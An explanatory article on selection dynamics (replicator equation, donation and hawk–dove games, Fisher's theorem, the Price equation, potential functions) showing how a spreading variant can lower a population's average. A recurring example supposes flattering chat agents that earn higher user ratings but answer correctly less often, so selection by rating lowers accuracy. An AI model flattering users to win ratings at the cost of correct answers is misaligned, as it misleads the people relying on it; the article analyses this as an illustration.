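# Relative fitness and mean objective: how selection among competing variants can lower a population's average

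## Variants, payoffs and the average: the basic terms

Selection is the process by which some types in a population become more common because they leave more copies than their rivals. Biologists first described it in organisms, but it occurs wherever members differ and how much each is copied depends on how well it does. Selection can raise or lower how well members do, on average, at whatever they compete over. In some cases, a type that outdoes its rivals spreads until it makes up nearly the whole population, and the average member ends up worse off than before the spread began.

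A *variant* is a heritable type in such a population. It may be a genotype, a strategy in a game, a trained policy (the decision rule a program learns) or a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model), as long as something copies it. A variant's *share* is the fraction of the population it makes up.

A variant's *payoff* is what it gets from the process that determines how many copies it leaves. In biology, this is absolute fitness. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 5 Summary*, a student's guide to selection, measures it by the number of offspring an individual contributes to the next generation or, for a genotype, the average number its carriers contribute. Outside biology, the payoff might be points in a game, money or a user's rating.

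The *mean payoff* is the average over the population, with each variant weighted by its share, and *relative fitness* is a variant's payoff compared with that mean. A variant with a payoff of 4 will spread where the mean is 3 and shrink where it is 5. Measured as a difference, relative fitness always averages zero across the population, because the members above the mean exactly balance those below it. Selection can therefore raise one variant's relative fitness but not the population's average relative fitness.

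The *objective* is whatever a designer, a user or a group cares about, and the third quantity, the *mean objective*, is its average over the population, again weighted by shares. Payoff and objective may be the same, or they may differ, as when a developer copies the chat agents that users rate highly but wants agents that answer correctly. Relative fitness determines which variant spreads, the mean payoff measures how well the population does on what governs copying, and the mean objective measures how well it does on what somebody wanted. None of the three follows from another by definition.

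People often judge competitors by *win rate*, the fraction of head-to-head contests that a variant wins against a stated set of opponents. The number means little if the opponents are unknown. If the members of a population play only each other, and a draw counts as half a win, the average win rate is 50 per cent however well they play, because each win is another member's loss.

The last term, *frequency dependence*, means that a variant's payoff changes with the shares of the variants around it. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, give as an early example the sex ratio, which was worked out by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. When daughters are scarce, parents who produce them have an advantage, which they lose as daughters become common.

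### The replicator equation

The standard rule for how shares move is the *replicator equation*. In words, a variant's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the mean payoff. Write xᵢ for the share of variant i, fᵢ for its payoff and M for the mean payoff, which is the sum of all the products xᵢfᵢ. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − M).

The term in brackets is relative fitness. It is multiplied by xᵢ because a variant with many copies has more of them to reproduce than a variant with few. A variant with no copies therefore stays at zero, so the equation only redistributes shares among variants already present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) credits the equation to Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979.

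*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that two different kinds of copying lead to this equation. In genetic copying, individuals reproduce at a rate proportional to their fitness. In cultural copying, individuals imitate those who do better, with a probability proportional to the payoff they expect to gain by switching. The same mathematics can therefore describe populations of living things, such as bacteria, and of things that are not alive, such as habits.

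With only two variants, A and B, the equation takes a form that Svensson and Connallon use when they go back over the classical models of selection on a single gene. If p is the share of A, and W with a subscript is the payoff of each variant,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B).

The mean has dropped out, leaving only the difference between the two payoffs. Selection of this kind therefore does not depend on the overall level of payoffs. Adding 100 to both payoffs, or subtracting 100 from both, does not change the path the shares follow.

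The odds of A are p/(1 − p), so a share of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Dividing the equation by p(1 − p) shows that the log-odds change at a rate of W_A − W_B. If the payoff difference is constant, they change linearly over time.

The form of the equation varies between sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the right-hand side by the mean payoff, because it starts from a generation-by-generation rule in which a variant's next share is its present share times its payoff, divided by the mean payoff. In that version, a given difference in payoffs changes the shares more slowly when all variants also receive a large common payoff. But the division changes the speed by the same factor for every variant, so in continuous time the population passes through the same sequence of shares, only faster or slower.

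All of this assumes that the population is large enough for luck to even out, that every individual is equally likely to meet every other, and that variants are copied without error. Real populations can break any of these assumptions. For example, luck alone can eliminate a favourable new mutation while it is still rare, and the equation leaves that out.

### The donation game

The donation game is one of the simplest cases in which the average falls. A cooperator lowers its own payoff by c to raise its partner's by b, and a defector does neither. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls the game the benchmark for testing the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation. That paper studies repeated play, in which a player can respond to its partner's earlier moves. Here, strangers meet only once, so there are no earlier moves to respond to.

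Take c = 1 and b = 3, and let x be the share of cooperators. A player of either kind meets a cooperator with probability x, so it receives 3x on average. Defectors keep all of it and earn 3x. Cooperators also pay their cost and earn 3x − 1. The mean payoff is

x(3x − 1) + (1 − x)(3x) = 2x.

Each member earns 2 in a population of all cooperators and nothing in one of all defectors. This agrees with the general result in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* that the average payoff is (b − c) times the rate of cooperation.

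At every value of x, defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators, so the log-odds of cooperation fall by 1 per unit of time. The log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.2, at x = 0.9 and about −2.2 at x = 0.1. It therefore takes about 4.4 units of time for x to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and the mean falls from 1.8 to 0.2 over that period.

| Time | Cooperators' share | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
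|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 2.70 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.14 | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 4.4 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Defectors have a higher payoff than cooperators in every row of the table, and whenever the two meet, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Yet by the end, when defectors have taken over the population, a defector's payoff is only 0.3, much less than a cooperator's at the start.

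The reason lies in who bears the cost of a switch. When a defector replaces a cooperator, the newcomer saves 1 and other players lose 3, a net loss of 2. Only the saving of 1 appears in the comparison between the two variants, because the lost benefit falls on cooperators and defectors alike. *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) reduces the replicator equation for this game to a single line, with u for the cooperators' share:

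du/dt = −cu(1 − u).

The benefit b does not appear in this expression, so it has no influence on whether or how fast defection spreads, but it does determine whether the mean rises or falls as a result. If b is raised from 3 to 30, cooperation disappears on the same schedule, but the mean now falls from 26.1 to 2.9. If b is lowered to 0.5, less than the cost of helping, the schedule is again the same, but the mean rises as cooperators vanish because helping was a net loss.

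A population of only cooperators would stay that way, since there would be no defectors to copy. But this equilibrium is unstable. If one member in a thousand defects and c = 1, defectors make up half the population after about 6.9 units of time.

### When payoffs are fixed

The result is different if each variant's payoff stays the same whatever the shares, which *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* calls constant selection. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, illustrate it with three variants whose payoffs are 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the three start with equal shares, so the mean is 2. Under the replicator equation, the best variant's share is 67 per cent after one unit of time and the mean is about 2.58. After two units, the share is 87 per cent and the mean is 2.85. Eventually the best variant makes up almost the whole population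 and the mean is close to 3.

When no member's payoff depends on the other members, selection can only raise the mean, because it replaces members who have lower payoffs with members who have higher ones, and no loss elsewhere can offset the gain. Bratus and colleagues show that the mean rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs in the population, which is the simplest form of Fisher's theorem on natural selection. This variance is never negative, and it reaches zero only when all remaining members have the same payoff.

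The middle variant in this example shows the difference between payoff and relative fitness. Its payoff is always 2. When most of the population is the worst variant, that payoff is above average, so the middle variant spreads. Once the mean passes 2, the same payoff is below average, and the variant's share of the population begins to shrink.

Suppose that in another two-variant population, one variant always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. The payoff difference is 1, as in the donation game. If the better variant and the defectors each start at 10 per cent of their populations, their shares match at every moment and reach 90 per cent after 4.4 units of time. Over that period, the mean rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with fixed payoffs but falls from 1.8 to 0.2 in the donation game. An observer who knew only the shares and win rates could not tell which population was getting worse, because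 the shares are identical and the spreading variant comes out ahead in both.

Frequency dependence makes the fall in mean payoff possible but not inevitable. Bratus and colleagues also consider a population in which each variant's payoff grows in proportion to its own share. These payoffs are frequency-dependent, but the mean never falls.

The geneticist Sewall Wright, who gave biology the image of a population climbing a landscape of mean fitness, also described the limits of that image. In *Statistical Genetics and Evolution* (1942), he stressed that his formula for selection as a climb assumed constant selective values for the genotypes. The formula needs an extra term when those values depend on gene frequencies. He mentioned competition within a brood as a case in which gene frequencies change although the landscape of mean fitness is flat. Svensson and Connallon credit him as the first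 to note that selection need not maximise a population's mean fitness.

### Two routes to a falling average

Selection can lower an average because the spreading variant harms others. In the donation game, the standard example, a defector gains less than its partners lose, so the mean payoff falls. This can happen even if the payoff is exactly what everyone cares about, so choosing a better score would not prevent it.

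The average objective can also fall because *selection rewards something other than the objective*, even if no member harms any other. In the earlier example, suppose that flattering chat agents always get a rating of 8 and plain-spoken ones always get 7, that a developer copies agents according to their ratings, and that the flatterers answer correctly 60 per cent of the time and the others 90 per cent. As flatterers go from 10 to 90 per cent of the population, the mean rating rises from 7.1 to 7.9, as it must with fixed payoffs, but the average rate of correct answers falls from 87 to 63 per cent. Both causes can operate at once, when a variant spreads because it does well on a measure other than the objective and also harms other members.

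## Why the average can fall while selection works

In the donation game, the mean falls because a defector saves less than others lose. The same reasoning applies to any two competing variants. In a short derivation, Svensson and Connallon divide the change in mean payoff into a part that is never negative and a part that can be positive or negative.

### Splitting the change in the mean

As before, p is the share of variant A, and W_A and W_B are the payoffs of A and B, either of which may depend on p. The mean payoff is

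M = pW_A + (1 − p)W_B.

Suppose p rises slightly. The mean changes for two reasons. Some members of type A have replaced members of type B, which changes the mean by W_A − W_B per unit of share. In addition, members who have not been replaced may now earn more or less than before, because their payoffs depend on p. Write S for the average slope of the payoffs with respect to p, weighted by shares:

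S = p(dW_A/dp) + (1 − p)(dW_B/dp).

Together, dM/dp = (W_A − W_B) + S. The replicator equation gives the speed at which p moves, dp/dt = p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B). Multiplying the two expressions gives

dM/dt = p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B)² + S(dp/dt).

The quantity p(1 − p)(W_A − W_B)² is the variance of payoffs in the population. This *variance term* is the gain from replacing low earners with high earners at current payoffs, and it cannot be negative. The *feedback term*, S(dp/dt), is the average change in payoffs caused by the shift in shares. If payoffs do not depend on shares, the feedback term is zero and the mean cannot fall. The mean falls when the feedback term is negative and larger in size than the variance term.

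In the donation game, cooperators' and defectors' payoffs always differ by c, so the variance term is c²x(1 − x), where x is the share of players who cooperate. Every player's payoff rises by b per unit increase in x, and x changes at a rate of −cx(1 − x), so the feedback term is −bc·x(1 − x). The total is −c(b − c)x(1 − x), which is negative exactly when b exceeds c, the same condition under which more cooperation raises the average payoff. With b = 3, c = 1 and x = 0.9, the variance term is 0.09 and the feedback term is −0.27, so the mean falls at a rate of 0.18.

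A variant with only a small advantage can still lower the average as it spreads. The variance term depends on the square of the payoff difference, while the feedback term depends on the difference itself. Halving the difference while keeping the slope S the same cuts the variance term to a quarter but the feedback term only to half. Suppose a defector saves 0.1 instead of 1 by withholding a benefit of 3. Defection then spreads a tenth as fast, but the loss to others is 30 times the saving instead of three times.

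Feedback can also raise the mean. If each variant's payoff equals its share of the population, the feedback term equals the variance term, so the mean rises twice as fast as it would from the variance term alone.

The total change in the mean can even switch from positive to negative as a variant spreads. Svensson and Connallon describe a variant A that has an advantage while it is rare and loses it as it becomes common, competing against a variant B whose payoff is constant. To put numbers on their example, suppose B's payoff is 8 and A's is 10 − 4p, where p is A's share of the population. The mean is 8 before A arrives, rises to 8.25 when A's share reaches 25 per cent, and falls back to 8 at 50 per cent. Selection favours A until that point, where its payoff equals B's and it stops spreading.

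### Hawks and doves

Selection eliminates one variant in the donation game. In the hawk–dove game, a standard model of animal contests, both variants survive and the fall in average payoff is permanent.

Two animals compete for a prize worth 2. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injured animal loses 4. A dove displays strength but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two doves meet, each gets 1 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the prize and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so each averages −1.

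Let p be the share of hawks. A hawk earns −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p on average, and a dove earns 1 − p. The mean payoff is 1 − 2p². In a population of doves, a rare hawk earns nearly 2 while the doves earn about 1, so hawks spread. Their advantage, 1 − 2p, shrinks as they meet each other more often and disappears at p = 0.5.

| Hawks' share | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Mean payoff | Variance term | Feedback term | Rate of change of the mean |
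|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 | +0.0576 | −0.0864 | −0.0288 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.92 | +0.0576 | −0.1344 | −0.0768 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.82 | +0.0336 | −0.1344 | −0.1008 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 | +0.0096 | −0.0864 | −0.0768 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean payoff falls from 1 to 0.5 and stays there. Each extra percentage point of hawks lowers every hawk's payoff by 0.03 and every dove's by 0.01, so the feedback is negative for both. The feedback is 1.5 times as large as the variance term at a hawk share of 0.1 and nine times as large at 0.4, because the payoff difference between hawks and doves has narrowed.

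At the end, hawks and doves both earn half of what a dove earned before the hawks came. A hawk still beats every dove it meets, but it no longer earns more than a dove overall. Selection doesn't move the population back towards all doves, because if the hawks' share falls below one half, hawks again earn more than doves and their share rises.

Whether selection raises or lowers the mean payoff depends on where the population starts. If nine in ten are hawks, the mean is −0.62. Doves then have the higher payoff, and their spread raises the mean to the same 0.5.

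### What Fisher's theorem claims

In 1930, Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He stated that the rate at which a species' fitness increases equals its genetic variance in fitness, and he compared the result to the second law of thermodynamics. Most biologists took him to mean that selection always raises mean fitness. The hawk–dove game refutes that claim, because at a hawk share of 0.1 the variance is positive but the mean is falling. Frank and Slatkin (1992) point out in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that genetic models refute it too. For example, mean fitness can fall when two genes close together on a chromosome alter each other's effects.

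Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher was right and that his readers had misunderstood him. Price mostly blamed Fisher's writing for this. On Price's reading, the increase described by the theorem is only the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher ascribed to natural selection. Fisher assigned the rest to the environment, in which he included climate, crowding, rival species and, less obviously, the changing frequencies of genes within the population.

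Price made the division exact by writing mean fitness as a sum over genes, with each gene contributing its frequency times its average effect on fitness. If the frequencies change while the effects stay fixed, the mean rises at a rate equal to the *additive genetic variance*, the part of the variance in fitness that the genes' separate average effects account for. Any further change comes from changes in the effects. For two variants that copy themselves exactly, holding the effects fixed gives the variance term, and the feedback term is part of what Fisher counted as change in the environment.

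On this reading, the theorem holds in the donation game even while the mean falls. When nine in ten players cooperate, natural selection in Fisher's sense adds 0.09 to the mean per unit of time. This is how much the mean would rise as defection spread if everyone kept receiving as much help as before. The mean falls because the spread of defection reduces the help players receive.

Price argued that selection always improves a species for the conditions of an instant earlier. Because conditions keep changing, these improvements need not accumulate. He judged mean fitness to be "about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase", but gave no count of cases to support this.

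Fisher had little interest in the total change in mean fitness. He measured fitness as a growth rate, births minus deaths. Mean fitness must stay near zero over the long run, because otherwise the species would either overrun the earth or die out. Frank and Slatkin recount that he later protested that he had never written about mean fitness in the way his rival Sewall Wright supposed.

Fisher did give an equation for the total, which Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher’s fundamental theorem of natural selection*, revives and extends:

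dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

Here W is the additive genetic variance, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C represents the effect of crowding, where C is a constant. If W and D stay constant, M settles at C(W − D). Selection then continues to raise the mean at rate W, but deterioration and crowding together lower it at the same rate, so the mean stays constant.

### The dispute over the theorem

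Price's reading largely settled what the theorem means, but biologists still disagree about whether the partial change is worth knowing. Price thought the theorem was correct but less important than Fisher believed. He complained mainly that the standard of fitness shifts from moment to moment, and he wanted a theorem about improvement by a fixed standard. The mathematician Warren Ewens, who reached a similar reading of Fisher, was also disappointed.

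Frank and Slatkin defended the partial change with a puzzle about birds. In many species, clutch size varies genetically and larger clutches seem to leave more offspring, yet average clutch size does not grow. In a model by Cooke and colleagues, which Frank and Slatkin recast in Fisher's terms, a bird's clutch size depends on the size of its territory, which depends on how aggressive it is compared with the average bird. Aggressive birds get more land and lay more eggs, so aggressiveness spreads. But the total area stays the same, so when all the birds have become more aggressive, the average territory is no larger than before, and stiffer competition has cancelled the gain from selection.

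The split explains why a field biologist could measure strong selection for large clutches and see no change in clutch size over the years. Looking only at the total change would hide the selection, and looking only at selection would lead the biologist to predict an increase that doesn't happen.

Grafen reports that mathematical population geneticists now mostly accept the theorem as true but doubt its biological significance. He thinks it is significant. Fisher wanted a mathematical version of Darwin's argument that selection is an improving process, and that requires isolating the effect of selection. Grafen says the critics have proposed no alternative. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, sees no resolution between the two camps and recommends understanding both.

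The critics have the stronger case on whether a population will end up better off, because that depends on the sign and size of the feedback term, and Fisher's theorem limits neither. Frank and Slatkin themselves concede that the theorem "provides no general statement about evolutionary change".

Even when the mean falls, the variance in fitness reflects how quickly the population's composition is changing. Baez (2021), in *The fundamental theorem of natural selection*, proves a version of the theorem that holds even when each type's fitness depends on the numbers of all the others. In that version, the variance determines how fast the types' shares change, as measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. In the donation game, the variance is largest when the population is evenly split, which is also when cooperation declines fastest.

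### The Price equation

The split for payoffs is a special case of a more general rule, the *Price equation*, which applies to the average of any measurable trait. The trait could be body size, aggressiveness or how often a chat agent answers correctly. Let z be a member's value of the trait and z̄ the population's average. Let w be the member's payoff divided by the mean payoff, so that w averages 1. Over one generation,

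Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + Ave(wΔz).

Cov(w, z), the covariance between payoff and trait, is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Δz is the difference between a member's trait and the average trait of its copies. Ave(wΔz) is the average of that difference, weighted by how many copies each member leaves. This term covers everything that changes the trait between a parent and its copies, including copying errors and changed surroundings.

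Frank shows that the equation follows from the ordinary rule for the change in a product. The average z̄ is a sum of shares multiplied by trait values. If type j has share qⱼ before selection, its share afterwards is qⱼwⱼ, a change of qⱼ(wⱼ − 1). If the trait values stay fixed, the average changes by the sum of qⱼ(wⱼ − 1)zⱼ, which is the covariance. If the trait values then change while the new shares stay fixed, the average changes by the sum of qⱼwⱼΔzⱼ, which is Ave(wΔz). The equation is exact because these two terms add up to the total change in the average.

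Suppose that the flattering chat agents from the previous section are still 10 per cent of the population and that each agent leaves copies in proportion to its rating. Dividing the ratings of 8 and 7 by the population mean of 7.1 gives a w of about 1.127 for flatterers and 0.986 for the others. The covariance between w and the rate of correct answers is about −0.38 percentage points, so if the copies are perfect, the average rate falls from 87 to about 86.6 per cent in one generation. If every copy also lost one percentage point of accuracy, Ave(wΔz) would be −1, and the total fall would be about 1.4 points.

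When the trait is payoff itself, the covariance becomes the variance of payoffs divided by their mean. This is the earlier variance term, written for separate generations. Ave(wΔz) then contains the feedback from changing shares, along with the effects of miscopying, which the replicator equation leaves out. Miscopying can therefore lower the mean even if no variant's payoff depends on the others. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses the Price equation to show that, with fixed payoffs, the mean is certain to rise only when mutation is very rare. For example, if every member of a population earns 2 and a tenth of the copies come out as a variant that earns 1, selection has no initial variance to act on and the mean drops to 1.9.

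The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever the facts are and explains none of them by itself. Frank compares it with a method economists use to divide an income gap between two groups. One part reflects differences in characteristics such as education, and the other reflects differences in how much those characteristics pay. Both methods describe a change exactly, but treating either part as a cause requires further assumptions. Forecasting the next generation's average also requires knowing Δz in advance, which takes a model of how members affect each other. Biologists also apply the equation to populations divided into groups, to separate selection between groups from selection within them.

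### How often random payoffs lower the mean

Examples such as hawk–dove show that the mean can fall but not how often it does. One way to find out is to generate many games at random.

In *Frequency-dependent selection with dominance*, Asmussen, Cartwright and Spencer (2004) modelled a sexual population with a single gene in two versions. One version is completely dominant, so an individual that carries both looks the same as one that carries two copies of the dominant version. This leaves only two visible types. Individuals meet in pairs, and an individual's fitness depends on its own type and the types it meets. On the way to equilibrium, mean fitness can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In simulations with random fitnesses and starting conditions, mean fitness ended lower than it began in 20 per cent of cases, by more than 17 per cent on average.

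The 20 per cent figure is well below Price's roughly even odds, but the two are not strictly comparable because Price was considering all environmental change. It is also not an estimate for real species, because their interactions are not random draws. The size of the fall is even less general, because adding the same large amount to every fitness would make the same absolute fall a smaller percentage.

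Huang, Werner and Traulsen (2012), in *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness*, studied what happens when a single mutant enters a uniform population. Their model has no sexual reproduction and follows the replicator equation. Residents earn d when they meet each other. The mutant brings three new payoffs:

- b, which a mutant earns against a resident;
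- a, which a mutant earns against another mutant;
- c, which a resident earns against a mutant.

The model draws a, b and c independently from the same distribution, and each exceeds d with probability θ. A rare mutant meets almost only residents, so it spreads if b is greater than d, which has probability θ. It then replaces the residents if a is greater than c, and coexists with them if a is less than c.

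In both cases, the mean ends below d exactly when a and c, the payoffs from meeting a mutant, are both below d. The condition holds when residents and mutants both do worse against a mutant than residents do against each other, as in the donation game and hawk–dove. Since a and c are independent of b, a mutant that succeeds lowers the mean with probability (1 − θ)².

| θ | Mutant dies out | Mutant spreads and the mean rises | Mutant spreads and the mean falls |
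|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 15.3% | 14.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |

If payoffs did not depend on shares, every entry in the last column would be zero. With frequency dependence, the average falls more often than it rises when θ is below about 0.29. Huang and colleagues note that biologists usually regard small values of θ as the realistic ones. At θ = 0.1, about four in five successful mutants lower the population's average. In simulations with a long series of mutations and several coexisting variants, the average likewise fell when θ was small and rose when it was large.

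This result depends largely on the three payoffs being independent. A mutant that succeeds against residents may well succeed against its own kind too, and Huang and colleagues expect such correlations to move the outcome towards the case of fixed payoffs, in which the mean never falls.

They also analysed a model with linked payoffs, in which a mutation changes its carrier's payoff by ε and the payoff of anyone who meets the carrier by δ. The mutant spreads whenever ε is positive, whatever δ is, and once it has taken over, the mean has changed by ε + δ. The donation game is an example, with ε = 1 and δ = −3. How often such mutants lower the mean depends on how the two effects are distributed, so no single percentage holds for every population.

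## When selection climbs a single function, and which one

Wright's image of a population climbing a landscape needs a height for every possible mix of variants. Mean payoff is the obvious choice, and it is the right one when payoffs are fixed. In the donation game, selection steadily lowers mean payoff, but it could still be raising some other function of the variants' shares. Depending on the payoffs, selection may raise the mean, raise another function of the shares, or cycle without steadily raising any function.

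### Potential functions and steepness

A *potential function* is a single function V of the variants' shares whose slopes match the differences in payoff. For every pair of variants i and j, and at every mix, V changes at a rate of fᵢ − fⱼ per unit of share moved from j to i.

If such a function V exists, it never falls under the replicator equation. *Metastability in Stochastic Replicator Dynamics* (Avrachenkov and Borkar, 2018) shows that V rises at a rate equal to the variance of its slopes, weighted by shares. The slopes differ by the same amounts as the payoffs, so this rate is also the variance of payoffs, which is the variance term of the previous section. V therefore keeps rising until all the remaining variants have the same payoff.

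Selection also takes the steepest route up V, provided that distance has a suitable definition. Steepness is height gained per unit of distance, so the steepest direction depends on how one measures distance between two mixes. The *Shahshahani metric*, named after the mathematician who introduced it in 1979, gives a small change in the shares a squared length of

(dx₁)²/x₁ + (dx₂)²/x₂ + … + (dxₙ)²/xₙ.

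Dividing by the share makes a change in a rare variant's share count as a longer step. With two variants, the same small change is about five times as long when one has a 1 per cent share as when both are equally common. A path that climbs the most per unit of this distance changes the shares of rare variants slowly, as the replicator equation does.

In the earlier example of three variants with fixed payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, the steepest way to raise the mean depends on how distance is measured. By ordinary distance, it is always to replace the worst variant with the best and leave the middle one's share unchanged. Selection instead follows the steepest direction by the Shahshahani metric. If the best variant has a share of 1 per cent, the middle one 49 and the worst 50, selection raises the middle variant's share at a rate of 0.240 and the best variant's at only 0.015, while the worst variant's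 falls at 0.255.

If we use the square root of each share as a coordinate, every mix becomes a point on a sphere, because the squared coordinates are the shares, which add up to 1. Avrachenkov and Borkar use this known transformation to turn selection with a potential into ordinary steepest ascent on the sphere's surface.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, a 2026 paper, proves that the potential is unique apart from an added constant. So a population climbing some other function by the steepest route cannot also be climbing the mean by the steepest route, unless one function's slopes are a constant multiple of the other's.

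### When both sides earn the same

Suppose members meet in random pairs and variant i earns aᵢⱼ from meeting variant j. The table of these numbers, called the payoff matrix, is symmetric if aᵢⱼ always equals aⱼᵢ, meaning that both members of a pair earn the same. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call games with a symmetric payoff matrix partnership games and give half the mean payoff as their potential. Selection then climbs the mean payoff itself, which rises at a rate equal to twice the variance of payoffs.

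The mean cannot fall here because no variant can raise its own payoff while lowering its partner's. A newcomer that adds to its own payoff in an encounter adds the same amount to its partner's, so the feedback term equals the variance term.

Partnership games matter in biology because the classical model of selection on a single gene is one of them. The variants are alleles (versions of the gene), and each individual carries two. Karev, Novozhilov and Berezovskaya (2009), in *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation*, explain that the matrix is symmetric because aᵢⱼ is the fitness of an individual carrying alleles i and j, and that mean fitness rises if these fitnesses are constant. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1958 that it rises at the greatest possible rate. Shahshahani's metric supplied the measure of distance that this principle needs and, as Sigmund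 (1984) notes in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, originally lacked.

More generally, according to Sigmund, the mean is a multiple of the potential whenever every term of the potential is a product of the same number of shares. With fixed payoffs, that number is one and the mean equals the potential. With partnership games, it is two. If members met in threes and all three always earned the same, it would be three, and the mean would rise at three times the variance.

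Selection that never lowers the mean may still fail to maximise it. Suppose three variants earn 3, 2 and 1 from meeting their own kind and nothing from meeting the others. This payoff matrix is symmetric, so the mean never falls. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026), in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, show that the variant with the largest product of payoff coefficient and starting share wins. With starting shares of 20, 35 and 45 per cent, the products are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.45, so the second variant takes over. The mean rises from about 0.57 to 2, but it would be 3 in a population made up entirely of the first variant.

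### Climbing something other than the mean

With only two variants, a potential V always exists. The state of the population is a single number, the share x of one variant, and V is the running total of the payoff difference as x increases. In the donation game, where x is the share of cooperators, the difference is always −c, so V = −cx. The mean is (b − c)x. If b exceeds c, the mean rises with x while V falls.

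V is minus the average cost that members bear, so selection raises V by reducing that cost. With c = 1, V rises from −0.9 to −0.1 as defection spreads from 10 to 90 per cent of members. When nine in ten members cooperate, V rises at a rate of 0.09, which equals the gain that Price's reading of Fisher attributes to natural selection.

Sigmund (1987), in *Game Dynamics, Mixed Strategies and Gradient Systems*, works out potentials for the hawk–dove game and for Fisher's sex ratio. In the sex-ratio model, a parent's payoff is its expected number of grandchildren. If m is the fraction of sons in the population, a parent that produces a fraction p of sons earns

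p/m + (1 − p)/(1 − m),

in suitable units, so the rarer sex is worth more. The potential is the logarithm of m(1 − m), which is highest when half of all offspring are male.

| Game | Potential | Highest potential at | Mean payoff | Highest mean at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | −x | no cooperators | 2x | all cooperators |
| Hawk–dove | p − p² | half hawks | 1 − 2p² | no hawks |
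| Sex ratio | log of m(1 − m) | half sons | 2 | every mix |

The mean in the last row is constant because every grandchild has exactly one father and one mother, so sons as a group and daughters as a group contribute equally, whatever their numbers. A landscape of mean payoff would therefore be flat, yet selection still pushes the population towards an even sex ratio. Sigmund remarks that animal breeders know a female-biased ratio gives faster overall growth, but growth is a different quantity from mean payoff, and selection in this model does not maximise it either.

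The sex-ratio potential also works for any number of variants that produce sons in different proportions, because the payoffs depend on the population only through m. Sigmund also tried more than two sexes, each able to mate with all the others. A potential still exists, and it is highest when the sexes are equally common. This somewhat disappointed him, since he would have liked the model to eliminate all but two.

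For pairwise encounters, there is a general account of how a potential and the mean come apart. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that adding the same constant to every entry in a column of the payoff matrix leaves the replicator equation unchanged. Column j lists what each variant earns from meeting variant j, so the constant is a bonus, cⱼ, that everyone gets from such a meeting. It cancels in any comparison between variants but still counts towards the mean. If someone starts from a partnership game with potential V and adds bonuses of this kind, the new mean is

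M = 2V + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ.

The donation game has this form. In its partnership part, both players lose c for each cooperator in the pair, which gives V = −cx. The bonus for meeting a cooperator is b + c. The mean payoff is −2cx + (b + c)x, or (b − c)x, as before. Selection raises V, but the mean payoff falls if the average bonus falls more than twice as fast as V rises.

### The triangle condition

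For pairwise encounters, Sigmund shows that a potential exists only if the payoff matrix is a partnership game plus column bonuses. With three or more variants, this is a real restriction. There is a direct test for it, which every set of three variants i, j and k must pass:

aᵢⱼ + aⱼₖ + aₖᵢ = aⱼᵢ + aₖⱼ + aᵢₖ.

The margin of i over j is aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ, the amount by which i outearns j when they meet. The test requires the margins of i over j, j over k and k over i to add up to zero. If i outearns j by 2 and j outearns k by 3, then i must outearn k by 5. Equivalently, it must be possible to give each variant a rating so that the margin of i over j is always i's rating minus j's.

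Heights in a landscape follow the same rule. Someone who walks from one place to a second, then to a third and back to the start, climbs exactly as much as they descend. If the gains around a triangle of variants do not cancel, no assignment of heights can reproduce them. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a version of this condition for payoffs that are not simple averages over pairs. It replaces each matrix entry with the slope of one variant's payoff with respect to another's share.

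Some games with many variants have a rating. In a donation game with several levels of generosity, a player of level s loses sc and gives its partner sb. The less generous of two players outscores the other by (b + c) times the difference in their levels, so a rating exists. The potential is −c times the average level, and the mean is (b − c) times the average level. Selection therefore favours the least generous variant, and the mean falls throughout if b exceeds c.

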